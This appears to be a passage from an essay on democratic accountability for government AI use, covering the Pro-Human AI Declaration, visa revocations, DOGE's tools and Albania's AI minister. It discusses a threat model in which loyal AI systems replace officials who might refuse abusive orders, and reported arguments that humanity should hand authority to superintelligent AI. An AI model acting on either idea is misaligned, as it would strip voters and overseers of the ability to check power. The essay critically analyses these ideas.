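Hamilton thought a single executive was safe only if the president depended on the people and had to answer for his conduct, and the Constitution provided for elections every four years and for impeachment. Blame also becomes less precise when all of it falls on one person. If one leader answered for all of the more than 400 AI systems on Canada's register, voters could only judge her on everything together, and she could win re-election despite a bad fraud score as long as the economy was growing. She might also overrule experts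 who are right, as the Australian lawyers who warned about averaging were.

### What the "humans first" campaign wants

In the United States, the promise of human control became a political campaign in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is behind it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive campaigners among the declaration's backers. More than 900 people have signed, including Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump in his first term, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

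The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human intelligence) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several of their other demands relate to accountability.

| Demand | What it would require | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Failure transparency | When an AI system causes harm, people can establish why and who is responsible | Information |
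| Independent oversight | Outsiders review highly autonomous systems before development and can prohibit them | Questioning, with the power to stop a project |
| No liability shield | Whoever deploys AI stays legally responsible for their actions | Consequences |
| Personal liability | Executives face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or prohibited products aimed at children | Consequences |
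| Off-switch | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | Human control only |
| Democratic authority | Major changes to work and society need democratic support | A public say beforehand |

Failure transparency and the ban on liability shields would help the man whose benefit stopped, because the agency could no longer blame its software. But most of the demands concern AI companies, and none would make a benefits agency publish its error rates. In a supplementary statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, comes closer by asking governments to set an example in how they buy and use AI. A dictator could accept the off-switch if his own staff operated it. He would find it harder to accept the demand for democratic authority, which rules out major changes by government decree as well as by corporate decision.

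The campaign's own poll of 1,004 likely voters found that 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, while 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated AI. This margin is much wider than the 56% to 44% in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, and the wording probably explains some of the difference. The popular option combined human control with oversight, so someone who wanted Congress to supervise AI and someone who wanted a strong president to command it could both have chosen it.

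On 15 September Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, spoke at the campaign's assembly in Washington. Both attacked the power of the technology industry but they disagreed about China, as Curi reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Sanders also said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of superintelligence.

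Trump, meanwhile, wanted AI development to accelerate, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*. Trump, Sanders and Bannon all campaign against elites on behalf of ordinary people, so populism does not determine a politician's position on AI. Sanders and Bannon count the companies that build AI among the elite. A president who wants faster development has to name a different elite, such as officials or a company he calls "woke", as Trump did with Anthropic.

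The campaign has not changed any of the accountability arrangements described so far, but its method is promising because its leaders are asking for statutes, which would bind whoever holds office next. Sanders and Bannon would hardly trust each other with unchecked power over AI, so both have a reason to prefer laws to a leader's personal control.

### Catch and Revoke

Other leaders have promised firm personal control and then used opaque software to exercise it. In March 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other groups the United States classes as terrorist. Students whose posts showed such support would lose their visas. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government first justified them under a 1952 immigration law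 and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students any evidence or explain what the AI tool contributed.

Rubio was clearly responsible for the revocations, since he defended them in public and spoke of taking visas away himself. But this did little to help a student find out why she had lost her visa. The software might have misread her post, an official might have disliked it, or a police database might have matched her name to an old traffic offence. Each mistake needs a different correction, and she could not tell which to ask for. Foreign students also cannot vote Rubio's party out.

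Judges obtained more answers. In April 2025, after students had filed more than 100 lawsuits, the government agreed to restore the student-status records that immigration officials had cancelled following criminal-records checks. Cancelling these records is a separate step from revoking a visa. Academic associations brought a broader case about the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. At the trial, an official testified that most of the names his team had investigated came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment.

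Young's ruling concerned the government's treatment of protected speech rather than the accuracy of an AI tool, and revocations continued. In January 2026 the State Department said it had revoked more than 100,000 visas of all kinds since Trump's return to office, about 8,000 of them from students. The courts had brought out some information, done some questioning and imposed a few consequences, while the programme's best-known defender had volunteered very little.

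### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut spending and staff. Elon Musk, its public face, promised to bring an unelected bureaucracy under the control of an elected president. Voters could therefore blame Musk for what DOGE did, but within a month a White House official told a federal court that he was a presidential adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions.

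One of DOGE's AI tools looked for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 as "munchable". It read only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. Its developer told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow the result. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, but such a review has the weaknesses Green identified, especially when the reviewers work for people who want savings.

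A more ambitious tool was meant to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations, according to a presentation that The Washington Post obtained in July 2025. Deciding which regulations the law still requires is a legal judgement, and dropping the rest is a political choice. Software can speed up the reading, but a legislator would need to know which rules the tool had marked, and why, in order to object.

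The administration argued in court that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to DOGE, so much of what the public learned about these tools came from leaks. In November 2025 the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before its mandate was due to end. Many of its staff had moved to other government jobs. Congress can still summon them, but no single office remains to answer for the tools they built or the cancellations that followed.

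### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, went further than Trump and put the software, Diella, in his cabinet. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website that helped people obtain official documents. In September Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", as Shehu recounts in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). These tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, have produced many of Albania's corruption scandals.

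The legal arrangement was clearer than the publicity about who was responsible for Diella. President Bajram Begaj's decree gave Rama direct responsibility, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). On paper, Albanians therefore know whom to blame, while most people never learn who is responsible for a fraud score. But one Facebook user predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The government also gave no details of who would supervise the software or how it would prevent manipulation.

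Parliament made little progress with its questions. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted during Rama's presentation, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. The avatar later addressed members from a large screen. It could read out a speech someone else had written, but members who wanted to know how the software would judge a bid still had to ask Rama.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse its director and deputy director of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, relaying an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Nobody had gone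 to trial by August 2026, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

Prosecutors said that the suspects used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their complaints, Tirana Times reported, and they suspect that one technology entrepreneur was kidnapped for this purpose. If the allegations are true, an incorruptible judge of bids would not have been enough, because software can score every bid it receives perfectly and still pick the wrong winner if criminals scare other companies out of competing. Prosecutors and a court uncovered the alleged scheme.

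Rama has kept promoting Diella. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created it to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. In November he said it would oversee a new centralised purchasing system, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama* (2026). Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), a report for the state broadcaster, credits "Minister Diella" with presenting the reform. Centralised purchasing might well reduce corruption, since software can compare prices across many tenders and notice when the same firms take turns winning. But as of February 2026 Diella was technically still a chatbot, and there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In August Rama still expected that it would eventually help evaluate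 tenders.

Albanians still seem to direct their anger at Rama rather than at the software. In June 2026 tens of thousands of people marched in Tirana to demand that he resign, in a movement that began over a coastal resort project. They had a person to blame, and their freedom to protest did not depend on Diella.

### Officials who can refuse

The most serious danger of combining a strong leader with obedient software is that nobody may be left to refuse an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alerted the country, and within days the House of Representatives had begun to consider impeachment.

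Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought applied this point to coups in 2025. People seizing power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one person could do that work instead. The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. Suppose a leader wants to stop benefits in districts that voted against her. If the order has to pass through 200 clerks, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one will is 87%. If five engineers can carry it out by changing a setting, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are only illustrative because real officials influence one another, but a leader who needs fewer people is less likely to encounter someone who objects.

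Supporters of strong leaders can reply that officials who refuse orders are a problem for democracy, because nobody elected them and they may be frustrating a programme that voters chose. DOGE's defenders said this about federal staff, and Weber also thought that an official should normally carry out orders he considers mistaken. The argument works against officials who quietly obstruct a lawful policy, but less well against someone like Richardson, who left his post and made the dispute public, which let Congress and the courts deal with it.

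Refusal is also an unreliable safeguard, as Robodebt showed by running for years. The case for keeping people in the process depends on rare refusals in extreme situations, and on most days employing them will only add to costs.

Developers could instead train models to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful. If the vendor decides, elected governments face the situation the US Defense Department feared with Anthropic. If the leader decides, the model won't refuse anything she wants. A legislature could set the limits and have an outside body test whether the model follows them, but there would still be no official to notice problems the legislature hadn't foreseen.

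### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should keep making such decisions at all. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based partly on unnamed sources, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared this to self-driving cars, which they said people should use if evidence shows they are safer.

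Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to hand decisions over to AI when lives or safety were at stake, though society would need time to adapt. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

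Executives at two of Anthropic's competitors rejected the idea of a handover, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

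On the day of the Axios report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that faster decisions do not justify giving up self-determination. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

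The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. All are building systems that do more work with less supervision, and all say people should remain in charge. Outsiders cannot tell from unnamed sources how many Anthropic employees hold the view Mills describes, or whether staff at other companies share it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called the view "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it.

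Amodei's distinction is much less clear for a benefits office than for a car. Checking one claimant's wages and entering a payment is a task. If software does this for every claimant in the country, using a threshold that parliament has never debated, the task is also a large part of how the state governs them. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over power, because an agency could automate one sensible task after another, much as Danaher feared.

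The statements also leave open which people should be in control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so human control of its models could mean control by one man. Voters don't elect the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei at least referred to democratic processes, and Altman called for international oversight when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. Neither statement obliges a company to give a legislature any information or lets anybody impose a penalty. In Bovens's terms, the dispute produced a public debate and a little information about what people inside the companies think, but no consequences for anyone.

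### Would an artificial politician do better?

If human leaders hide information and officials take bribes, voters might prefer to elect software. People have already tried to get chatbots elected. Alisa was meant to challenge Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built SAM with similar aims. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman sees the appeal of software that does not get tired, is hard to bribe and can draw on a huge number of facts.

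Lechterman objects that such proposals underestimate the job. A politician also has to bargain with opponents, manage staff, sit on committees and persuade people, and he thinks a chatbot could not do all this without human supervision. This objection may not last, because AI agents have become much more capable since the first of these candidates appeared, and he accepts that an advanced one might do the job better than most people.

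Lechterman's objection to replacing votes with data is more durable. Some writers imagine a government that works out what citizens want from their purchases, travel and online activity, or that gives each citizen a bot to negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. Lechterman replies that online behaviour may reveal people's vices better than their values, and that many theorists think people form and test their political views by arguing with one another. A voter might at first want the state to stop every payment that the fraud score flags, then change her mind after learning in a debate that 85% of the people it flags are innocent. A system that had already acted on her first preference would have denied her the chance to reconsider.

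Lechterman then considers an AI ruler that follows its own judgement about justice and governs better than any parliament. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept such a ruler, and even see handing over power as a moral obligation. Many philosophers answer that democracy also expresses people's equality, because giving some citizens more power than others treats those citizens as superior. Lechterman doubts that this answer is enough, because a machine is not a fellow citizen and would not enjoy the privileges of a ruling class. He finds more promise in the objection that people under an AI ruler could not see the laws as their own work and might feel like strangers in their own society. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept it in return for much less injustice.

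A more practical objection is that an AI ruler could not be held accountable because, like a fraud score, it cannot face consequences. Voters could demand a replacement, but somebody would have to decide when the ruler had failed, retrain it and check the new version. If one person or company had that power, they would be the real leader, and the public would need to be able to question and remove them in the usual way. If nobody had it, people would have given up human control as well as democratic control, and a mistake by the ruler might be permanent.
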